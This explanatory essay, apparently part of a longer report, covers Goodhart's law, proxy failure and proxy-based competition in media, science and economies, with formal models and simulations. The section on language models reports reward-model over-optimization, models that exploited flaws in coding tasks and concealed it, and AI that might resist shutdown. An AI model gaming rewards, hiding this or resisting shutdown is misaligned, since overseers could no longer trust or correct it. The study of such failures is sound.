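# Economies That Optimize One Measure, and What Happens When AI Outperforms People on It

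## Measures, goals and economies that reward one number

Large societies distribute money, jobs and attention partly on the basis of numbers. Video platforms promote the clips that hold viewers longest. Universities favour researchers whose papers other researchers cite, and governments defend their record with the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Few people want watch time, citations or GDP for their own sake. They want to understand what is happening in the world, have findings they can rely on, and live well. Societies use the numbers as proxies for these goals because the numbers can be counted. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce articles, videos, research papers and many other things that are scored this way, and can also do some of the scoring.

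The goal of such a system is what people keep it running to achieve. The proxy is the measurable stand-in for that goal, used to decide who gets the rewards. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza (2022) defines the goal as whatever a society agrees that a competitive system should achieve. He concedes that the goal is often very hard to state precisely, and that the official one may be only a public justification. He still assumes that a goal exists, because without one there would be nothing for the proxy to diverge from.

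In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes between proxies that cover only some parts of a goal, proxies that cover the right parts with the wrong weights, and proxies that track something else that tends to accompany the goal. GDP fails mostly by omission. The goods and services it counts are part of living well, but so are leisure and unpaid care, which it leaves out. Clicks are a proxy of the third kind. They tend to accompany being well informed but are not part of it, so a misleading headline can collect clicks without informing anyone.

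### Why large systems rely on proxies

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that it is usually impossible to reward a goal directly. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails. The officials wanted fewer rats, but they could not continuously count the rats under the city. Even a perfect count would not have told them whom to pay, because a citywide total does not reveal any one catcher's contribution. Tails were something residents could deliver and officials could count. John and colleagues call this limit on what can be rewarded "legibility".

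Limited foresight also leaves gaps in a proxy, because closing them all would require its designers to predict everything people might do to raise it, and every consequence. The officials in Hanoi did not foresee that tailless rats would soon appear in the city, perhaps because residents had left them alive to breed, or that others would farm rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Scientific journals face the same limit. Braganza points out that editors would ideally know whether a study will replicate, meaning that researchers who repeat it get the same result, but they have to accept or reject the paper long before anyone finds out.

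The remaining reason is that a system has to choose. If a funder can compare any two applicants, and always prefers A to C when it prefers A to B and B to C, then it can rank all the applicants from worst to best and give higher numbers to those it prefers. These numbers exist even if the funder never writes them down, and however much judgement went into the ranking. The argument holds only if choices are consistent, as John and colleagues acknowledge. Some goals do not allow a consistent ranking, and a committee that reverses its preferences from one day to the next has no such numbers.

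A large system needs some proxy, but that does not determine how much should depend on it. The standard result in economic models of pay, which Braganza reviews, is that an employer should attach a weaker incentive to a worse measure, and pay a flat wage if the measure is useless. An employer can make that choice, but nobody can make it for science or the media as a whole, where the strength of the incentive depends largely on how many people compete for each place.

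### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England, including Charles Goodhart, found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. This suggested that interest rates alone should be able to control the growth of money, which the Bank used as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Similar relationships failed in other countries, and the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart made the point in a half-joking footnote for a conference in Australia in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies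 on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on university audits.

From 1976, British governments set targets for broad money, roughly cash plus bank deposits, to achieve low inflation. The Governor of the Bank of England reviewed the results in an October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*. Britain had hit only two of its last six annual targets, one of them after the government raised the target range. The ratio of national income to broad money had risen for most of the time from the Second World War to 1979, but had since fallen by 4% a year. Inflation, meanwhile, had fallen from a peak of over 20% to about 3%.

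So the proxy became unreliable, but Britain still made progress toward the goal. Goodhart's law in its original form is only the claim that targeted measures stop being informative, though people often cite it as a claim that targets do harm. The Governor attributed much of the growth in money to the end of financial controls and to new competition between banks and building societies. Nobody in that account was gaming the target, so the British episode is good evidence that a targeted measure can become unreliable, but weaker evidence that the targeting was the cause.

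The harmful case, in which raising the proxy no longer advances the goal or even sets it back, is called proxy failure. John and colleagues introduced the term for any divergence between proxy and goal under this kind of pressure. Neth limits it to cases in which the pressure eventually harms the goal, and looks for the formal conditions under which that happens.

Campbell's law comes closer than Goodhart's to a claim about harm. The American psychologist Donald Campbell studied how governments evaluate social programmes, and presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in 1974. He argued that the more people use a social indicator, such as a crime rate or test score, to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes beyond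 Goodhart. Campbell's examples include American police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the share of crimes recorded as solved rose while justice got worse.

Campbell's evidence was, as he said, predominantly anecdotal, but one of his anecdotes includes a comparison. In Chicago, people distrusted the vote counts, on which jobs and money depended, despite elaborate safeguards. They trusted the census, which had few safeguards but produced figures that politicians had little use for. Campbell also thought that achievement tests could be good indicators so long as teachers aimed at general competence rather than the test. If that is right, the quality of a proxy varies with what people stand to gain from raising it.

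Both laws concern changes in measures and institutions. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a change in people. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. For example, a walker has undergone value capture if they cancel dinner with friends to reach the day's step count, but not if they drop the step counter once it stops serving their health.

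### What a single proxy is

Every economy has more than one measure. A university hiring committee, for example, reads letters, listens to a talk and counts publications. Saying that an economy has a single proxy means only that all these considerations produce one ranking, and that the people at the top get the post, grant or audience that keeps them in the competition for the next round. Braganza therefore defines the proxy as a "summary metric of competitiveness", which may combine many familiar measures. He compares it to fitness in biology because a laboratory that wins trains the next generation of researchers, who take its habits with them.

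If the proxy is defined as whatever determines who wins, the claim that the system rewards its proxy is trivially true. To test the claim, someone has to name a particular number, such as citations or watch time, and check whether it predicts who wins.

American law schools are a fairly clear example of institutions rewarded on one number. Nguyen recounts a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the *US News & World Report* law school rankings. Before the rankings, some schools specialised in legal scholarship, some in corporate practice and some in serving their local communities. The magazine combined several figures into one rank, giving most weight to entering students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. Schools that kept to missions outside the formula fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. According to Espeland and Sauder,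 most schools gave up their original missions. Nguyen allows that the schools may have responded to incentives without changing their values, but he sees value capture in the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about the rank itself.

Media, science and national economies fit the same pattern, though not equally well.

| System | Goal | Proxy | Who keeps score | What a high score buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
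| Media | An informed or entertained audience | Attention, recorded as engagement: clicks, watch time, likes, shares | Platforms and advertisers | Prominent placement, advertising income |
| Science | True and relevant findings | Publications and citations | Journals, universities, funders | Posts, promotion, grants |
| National economies | Welfare | GDP growth | Statistical offices, with voters and lenders watching | Tax revenue, easier borrowing, political credit |

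John and colleagues list similar goals and proxies for the three systems, but for the economy they list profit beside GDP and name the market as the scorekeeper. That points to a difference between firms and countries. A company that never makes a profit closes, and a researcher who never publishes usually leaves academia, but a country that grows slowly survives. Governments respond to GDP because they fear losing votes, revenue and credit. Within the economy, it is firms that get weeded out, and they are judged on profit.

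Competition between firms can also limit the damage from a bad proxy, since a company that pays its staff for the wrong thing may lose ground to one that does not. Science as a whole has no such competitor, and Braganza doubts that anything limits the damage in this way for a whole society.

Braganza calls the possible result a proxy-economy. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, applies the term to a system in which much activity serves the proxy without advancing the goal. He offers academia as an example, because a substantial fraction of published research does not reproduce, and he thinks there is a strong case that rich economies are another. Well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount, while carbon emissions and the use of materials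 rise in proportion to income. The case against rich economies seems weaker than the case against academia. On these figures, growth in a rich country still adds some well-being, because a logarithm keeps rising even as it flattens. Whether that gain is worth having depends on how heavily one counts the environmental damage.

A proxy-economy is hard to recognise from inside because the people who run it judge it by the proxy. Braganza gets around this by looking at parts of the goal that play little role in the competition. Few careers have depended on whether a result replicates, so few people have had reason to inflate replication rates, and the rates remain informative. By the same reasoning, they would become less informative if universities started to hire by them.

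### Three ways AI can outcompete people

The claim that AI outcompetes people for attention, citations or growth can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

AI can win on volume by making more items more cheaply. Its share of all items produced then rises, whether or not anyone looks at them. Volume may be enough where the scorekeeper counts items, as a university does when it counts publications. Cheaper production does not by itself reduce the time and skill needed to check whether an item serves the goal.

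AI can also win on score, when the average item it makes does better on the proxy than the average item a person makes. For example, it might get more minutes watched per video, more citations per paper, or more revenue per hour of service. Such an item may also serve the goal better, or it may only score higher, and we can't tell which from the proxy alone.

Volume and score together determine AI's attention share, the fraction of human viewing, listening or reading that goes to items made by AI. Let *s* be the supply share, the fraction of all items that AI makes, and let *r* be the attention an average AI item gets relative to an average human one. The attention share is then *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*). If AI makes half of all items and each gets a tenth of the attention of a human item, its attention share is about 9%. If AI makes 90% of items and their appeal is just as low, its share is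 47%. If it makes only a tenth of items but each gets five times the attention of a human item, its share is 36%. AI can therefore displace more human work with many items that people mostly ignore than with a few that they love, and a high supply share alone is a poor guide to what people see.

Finally, AI can take over as the judge, whether that is the audience, the reviewer or the buyer. Automated accounts can play songs, a language model can referee a paper, and a software agent can choose a supplier and place the order. In the other two cases people still do the clicking, citing and buying, so the proxy keeps whatever information their choices carried. When AI is the judge, the score can rise without any human response. This can be an improvement, since a program that reruns every calculation in a paper may catch errors that a human referee has no time to look for. But one machine may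 also learn what another rewards, and the score can then rise without making any reader, patient or customer better off.

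## Why maximizing a partial measure can harm what it leaves out

Maximizing a proxy can be wasteful, raising a score without making anyone better off, but it can also set back the goal the proxy stands for. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how this setback happens when a designer gives an AI system an objective that leaves something out. Neth applies the same model to test scores and GDP, since the mathematics does not depend on who or what does the maximizing.

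### How omitted features fall to their minimum

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True utility measures how good a state is, and it rises with every feature. The proxy covers only some of the features and rises with each of those. Raising any feature uses more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. No feature can fall below its own lower bound. An optimizer, which could be a machine, a firm or a government, moves between possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

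If the optimizer settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound. Suppose one of them, such as the diversity of videos on a platform, is still above its minimum. Reducing it a little does not lower the proxy and frees some of the budget. The optimizer can use that budget to increase a feature the proxy does count, such as watch time, and so raise the proxy, which means the proxy was not at its maximum. The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature. An optimizer that does not aim to reduce diversity will still reduce it if doing so frees resources that can raise the proxy.

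The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that giving up some of one feature always allows more of another. A factory judged only on output may still look after its workers' health if sick workers produce less. The argument applies to features that the optimizer can give up without lowering its measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the designers leave out diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure, and maximize the sum of the other two, they get about 7.1 of each. Utility is then about 14.1 if the omitted features fall to zero. In the simulation, utility rose at first, levelled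 off and then fell, ending below its starting level whichever two features were maximized.

### When maximizing the proxy makes things worse

Whether the process does harm depends partly on where the world starts, as a smaller example from Neth shows. People care about two features, *x* and *y*, perhaps happiness and beauty, and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below zero. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state splits the budget equally, with *x* and *y* both at about 3.32 and utility at about 6.64. The proxy counts only *x*. It reaches its maximum when *y* is zero, where 2ʸ still uses 1 of the 20 and leaves 19 for 2ˣ. That makes *x* and utility both about 4.25.

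Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6 and some of the budget unspent. If the optimizer spends the rest on *x* before reducing *y*, utility rises to about 6.58. After that, *x* can grow only at the expense of *y*. Utility is back to 6 at (4, 2), and the optimizer keeps giving up more *y* for each unit of *x*, reaching a rate of 19 to 1 at the end. Utility finishes at 4.25, a clear loss from 6. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4, can also pass through (4, 2) and ends at the same point, so utility rises slightly overall.

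Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified a general condition, called Compactness, under which maximizing a proxy must end badly. It requires that, for every level of utility, the states that reach at least that level within resource limits form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds those limits or makes the outcome bad. They proved that Compactness holds exactly when maximizing any incomplete proxy will push utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

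Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It doesn't guarantee harm, because omitted features may not be able to fall far enough. In his own example, which satisfies Compactness, an optimizer that starts from (2, 2) leaves the world slightly better off because *y* cannot go below zero. Compactness also excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get. A formula can squeeze *x* + *y* into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states or the damage done by maximizing *x*, but Compactness then no longer holds.

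Neth proposes two other conditions, which depend only on how states compare. Minimal Balance holds if every best state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its minimum, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then end in a state worse than today's. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no possible state without *y* has a utility above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

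Accepting Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it is the claim that losing some unmeasured thing entirely would leave people worse off than they are now. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that people who cannot measure everything that matters should be wary of radical change. This is plausible where people already have a fair amount of the omitted feature. But a society that starts with little of anything is more like the world at (2, 2), and could gain from pursuing even a crude proxy.

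Neth also defines two measures of the loss from maximizing a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, which is about 2.40 in the example. It is the most utility anyone should give up to find and maximize true utility instead of the proxy. Actual proxy loss is today's utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 for a world that starts at (3, 3) and −0.25 for one that starts at (2, 2).

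All these results concern the long run. The optimizer may take any path to the proxy's maximum, so the model can't be used to predict how soon utility will start to fall, or how much it will rise first. Neth cites Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to rely on that.

A proxy can also fail when it covers everything but gets the weights slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward for reaching its final goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward, except that it also gives a reward one-twentieth as large for being at an intermediate step that is useful only for reaching the goal. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward stays at that step indefinitely, because a small, steady reward has a higher average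 than a large one that comes very rarely.

### Picking the top scorer from many candidates

Many systems choose among things that others have made, as a journal does with papers or a platform with videos. Even if nobody neglects what the measure leaves out, a candidate can win through a lucky measurement error. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2. Because value and error vary equally, a candidate's true value is, on average, half its score.

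The winner's expected score is therefore √2 times the expected maximum of the same number of standard normal draws, and its expected true value is half that score. For 100 draws, the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an expected maximum of 2.508, so the winner has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. For a million draws, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 4.87, so the averages are about 6.9 and 3.4.

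So the score overstates the winner's value, but choosing by it still works. Searching more candidates for a high score is one form of optimization pressure. In this case more pressure always helps, but the returns fall steeply, and multiplying the number of candidates by ten thousand less than doubles the winner's value.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Normal distributions have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, so an exceptional score usually requires both a good candidate and a lucky error. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the values are not, an extremely high score most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case, as the bar for selection rises, the average value of the candidates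 who clear it falls back to the average of the whole pool, so in the limit choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. If the errors are independent of value and have sufficiently light tails, and value has no upper limit, the average value of those selected grows without bound as the bar rises.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) modeled candidates whose true value was spread evenly from 0 to 1 and whose measurement errors followed a power-law distribution, which has heavy tails. As selection became stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates rose, then dropped sharply to where it had started. They call this strong Goodhart's law; in the weak form, further selection achieves nothing.

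El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be when errors are heavy-tailed. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9 across the whole pool, choosing fewer than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of anything people care about are that accurate. But how the error's tail compares with the tail of true value matters more than the error's tail alone. Where true value has the heavier tail, they found that a high score is an excellent guide to it.

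If a measure's errors are independent of value, selecting on it yields candidates who are, on average, no worse than the whole pool, because better candidates are always at least as likely to score above the cutoff. Selection can do worse than choosing at random only if the measure errs most in favour of bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have heavier tails for worse candidates. In that case, the expected value of the candidates selected falls without limit as selection tightens.

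They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how attached users become to whatever they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' score correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the highest score produced a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. They acknowledge that the simulation is too simple to be evidence about real platforms, but it gives a reason not to trust a proxy just because it correlates well with the goal in tests.

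Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can fail if the errors depend on value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of value, but only mediocre candidates have any error. Almost every extremely high score then belongs to a mediocre candidate, so selecting for high scores gains nothing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which the goal falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, because of how the errors depend on the goal.

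Limited resources create this kind of dependence. A video maker who skips fact-checking has more time for the title and thumbnail, so the score is most inflated for the least accurate videos.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Proxies fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one kind of failure may not work against another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, which often occur together.

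In regressional Goodhart, choosing a high score also means choosing a favourable error, as happens with the top scorer in the normal example. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will miss some better players who are shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest kind to overcome, because statistics can correct for it. Both are right, since a correction can fix the forecast without improving the choice. Halving every score in the normal example gives an accurate forecast of each candidate's value but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate wins.

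In extremal Goodhart, pursuing the proxy leads to conditions unlike those in which people observed its link to the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so the usual relation between measured wind and damage no longer holds. Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because data from ordinary conditions may not show that the relation will change.

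Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes how the measure relates to the goal. For example, building many windmills where the wind is strongest can slow the wind enough to make the original measurements misleading. In a more direct case, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the measure without any learning.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people or systems with aims of their own, such as the rat farmers of Hanoi. Manheim and Garrabrant call the general pattern a "cobra effect", after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty. They see Campbell's law as closest to adversarial Goodhart.

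### Over-optimization in language models

Some of the clearest measurements of proxy failure come from language models, because researchers can increase the optimization pressure step by step. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which serves as a proxy for human judgement.

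In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers could optimize a partial measure before the results got worse. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As they optimized further, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

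When Gao and colleagues kept the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). The variable *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. According to this formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. They chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. A similar formula, *d*(α − β log *d*), fitted the results for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one.

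If the only problem had been independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy, as the winner's value does in the selection calculation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on answer quality, although they could not rule out rare extreme errors in the models Gao and colleagues used.

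Later research has extended the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimization across several training methods and in systems that only select among finished answers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the original. Their new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They conclude that optimizing against a reward model resembles using noisy comparisons to choose among independent draws from a normal distribution, which is close to the simple selection problem above.

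These experiments measure the gap between one model and another, so they cannot show whether the gold model itself rewards answers that only look good to people. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Neth cites later research in which language models exploited flaws in coding tasks and concealed that they had done so.

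### What the remedies require

Neth argues that it isn't enough to demand consistent choices and do without a proxy, because a perfectly consistent AI system could still kill everyone. Anyone whose choices are consistent maximizes some utility function, but consistency doesn't limit what that function favors. Neth's other suggestions work only if people can observe more than a single proxy.

One possible remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the change in true utility for each unit of budget spent on it. Assuming Compactness, diminishing returns and rising costs, they proved that the world reaches its best state if the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features and all other features stay constant. The optimizer then only moves resources between the places where they do the most and the least good. But someone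 has to know how every feature affects true utility and hold constant even those outside the proxy. Neth points out that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy.

A more modest version puts the most sensitive features in the proxy and replaces them as conditions change. This guarantees improvement only near the current state, and only if the optimizer wastes nothing. People must also be able to revise the proxy before the optimizer moves too far, so a faster optimizer needs more frequent revision. Gao and colleagues calculated that if every round of retraining the reward model on fresh judgements worked equally well, the benefit would grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

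Another option is to use several proxies and set a minimum for each. This requires measuring every proxy, but not knowing true utility. In Neth's example, a rule that *y* may not fall below 2 would stop the optimizer at (4, 2), where utility is 6 instead of 4.25. But such a rule cannot protect a feature that nobody measures, and the theorem still applies to any feature left out. Adding a feature to a weighted total protects it less than setting a minimum does, because a high score elsewhere can offset its loss.

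The least demanding remedy is to stop when things start to get worse, which requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. In the example, an optimizer that starts from (2, 2) and spends its unused budget first would stop at (4, 2), having raised utility from 4 to 6. Gao and colleagues found that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, acted much like stopping early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for restraint. According to its theorems, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. However little information designers can supply, some proxy would improve on the present if they limited the agent's capabilities enough, but they would still have to find that proxy and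 the right limit.

It can be hard to tell even whether true utility is rising or falling. Damage may appear years after the decisions that caused it, and things can get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while optimizing the proxy is doing good. Someone must also be able to stop the optimization. Neth notes that officials may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Where many organizations compete on the same measure, one that stops alone may lose its place to those that continue.

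## How competition makes organizations serve the measure

The head of a laboratory may believe that counting publications no longer rewards good science, but her staff's contracts still depend on the next grant. If she switches to slower, more careful studies, her field becomes a little more reliable some years from now, but her group could lose its funding next spring. Braganza argues that competition regularly creates this kind of choice. Serving the proxy does uncertain, distant harm to society, while refusing to serve it does certain, immediate harm to colleagues, so many people would consider cutting corners more ethical. The people best placed to change the measure also did well by it, since successful scientists largely decide what counts as good science. Braganza calls it "lock-in" when a system keeps serving a proxy even though the people in it know what is wrong.

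### When measured work crowds out the rest

In the simplest case, an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that strongly rewarding the measured task can then do harm.

A cut-down version of their model needs only a little algebra. A teacher puts effort *m* into test preparation, which the school can measure, and effort *u* into everything else. She gets satisfaction *g* from each unit of either, and the school adds a reward *r* for each unit of *m*. The effort costs her *m*²/2 + *u*²/2 + *kmu*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and captures how much more tiring each task becomes when she also does the other. As long as she does some of both, the amounts that suit her best are:

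*m* = *g*/(1 + *k*) + *r*/(1 − *k*²)

*u* = *g*/(1 + *k*) − *kr*/(1 − *k*²)

A higher reward raises *m* and, unless *k* is zero, lowers *u*. If pupils gain *w* times as much from a unit of *u* as from a unit of *m*, even a small reward harms them whenever *kw* is more than 1. With *g* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *w* = 3, the pupils' total benefit, *m* + 3*u*, is about 2.67 without a reward. A reward of 0.5 lowers it to 2.33. At a reward of 1, the teacher does only test preparation and the benefit is 2. The benefit exceeds its original level only if the reward is above about 1.67, when the teacher does enough extra test preparation to make up the loss.

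The harm arises only because effort the teacher spends on one kind of work leaves less for the other. She does not cheat, and she values both equally. A school that notices the harm can lower *r*, but nobody sets *r* for a whole profession.

### A simulated profession

Braganza studied that case with a simulation, typically of 100 agents, who could represent researchers, doctors or companies. Each agent has a practice, a learned way of working, and decides how much effort to put in. In the model, the proxy and the goal are two directions with an angle γ between them. A practice is also a direction, at an angle θ from the proxy. An agent who puts in effort *e* adds *e* cos θ to the proxy and *e* cos(γ − θ) to the goal.

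The quality of the proxy, *i* = cos γ, is how much a unit of effort adds to the goal when the practice aims only at the proxy.

| Angle between proxy and goal | *i*: goal value per unit of effort aimed only at the proxy | Proxy value and goal value (equal) per unit of effort aimed halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.5 |

At 60°, a researcher who thinks only about citations still does half as much for science, per unit of effort, as one who thinks only about science. At 90° the citation-seeker's effort does nothing for science, and at 120° it does harm. A low *i* is easy to miss until people find practices that raise the proxy with less effort than practices that serve both the proxy and the goal.

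Competition, *c*, is the fraction of agents who are losing at any time. If *c* is 0.9, only the top 10% on the proxy are safe. Agents compare their score with the score that separates winners from losers, and a shortfall weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus, a figure from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They also get satisfaction *g* from each unit they add to the goal, which represents the wish to do the job well. Effort *e* reduces their satisfaction by *e*²/*t*, where *t* is talent. In each round, every agent considers a few changes in effort and picks the best. Some of the losers then leave the profession for good. A newcomer replaces each of them and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with small errors, but not the winner's talent.

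The cost of effort already puts agents that aim at the goal at a disadvantage. At 60°, an agent that aims only at the goal has to work twice as hard as one that aims only at the proxy to get the same score. Cost rises with the square of effort, so its cost is four times as high, and it would need four times the talent to bring that cost down to the other agent's level. Talent in the main runs had a standard deviation of only 10%, so differences in talent could rarely make up for this.

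Braganza first ran the model at 45° with agents who had no wish to do the job well. Some competition helped because agents worked harder and the more talented ones were more likely to stay. When competition was intense, agents with goal-oriented practices were the most likely to give up, even if they were talented, because they couldn't reach the winning score. Newcomers who copied the winners replaced them. After 100 rounds, average contributions to both the proxy and the goal were highest when about 60% of agents were losing. But some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners did.

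At 90°, proxy scores again peaked when about 60% of agents lost, but much less competition served the goal best. Anyone who judged the system by its proxy would have recommended too much competition. Above 90°, giving agents a stronger wish to serve the goal could lower their proxy scores, so a manager who looked only at scores might blame conscientious staff.

### What sets the level of corruption

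An earlier simulation of science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath included selection but gave agents no wish to do good work, and practices evolved until they served only the proxy. Braganza gave agents a moderate wish to do good work and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. Practices again drifted toward the proxy but stopped before they served it alone. The stopping point depended mainly on the angle between proxy and goal and on the strength of *g*, and little on the intensity of competition. More intense competition brought agents to that point sooner and left them less satisfied. In the long run, agents served the goal best when only about 20% of them lost.

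The wish to do good work restrains the shift toward the proxy by affecting how hard agents work. An agent whose practice does little for the goal gets little satisfaction from its work and so puts less effort into it. It can then lose to an agent that works harder, even if that agent's practice is slightly less proxy-oriented.

A simplification that is not in Braganza's paper shows where the balance lies. Suppose that agents get a fixed reward *r* for each unit of proxy instead of competing for places. Their best effort is then (*t*/2)(*g* cos(γ − θ) + *r* cos θ), and the practice that produces the highest proxy score satisfies:

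tan 2θ = *g* sin γ / (*r* + *g* cos γ)

If γ is 60° and *g* equals *r*, θ is 15°, a quarter of the way from the proxy to the goal. If *g* is zero, θ is also zero.

This equation describes agents that inherit their practices, where selection favours whatever scores highest. Agents that can choose their practices can also consider what the work is for. They pick the practice that satisfies them most, and tan θ, rather than tan 2θ, equals the expression on the right. In the example, θ is then 30°, so they end up exactly twice as far from the proxy as agents that inherit their practices. Similarly, when agents in Braganza's full model could choose their practices, they settled almost at once, at roughly twice the angle.

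It is uncertain how well this describes any real profession. The simulated patterns of effort resemble those in experiments, where people who fall far behind in a contest tend to stop trying. But Braganza acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the wish to do good work is relative to the fear of losing a career. He suspects that the angle in social systems is often closer to 90° than to 0°, because complex systems offer more ways to raise a score, but he has not measured it. The simulated agents also know exactly how much they contribute to the goal, which real people seldom do.

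If the model is roughly right, weakening competition mainly delays the final outcome. Braganza mentions partial lotteries, which fill some of the places by chance, as one way to weaken competition. Changing that outcome requires a better proxy or people who care more about the goal.

### When the measure replaces the goal in people's minds

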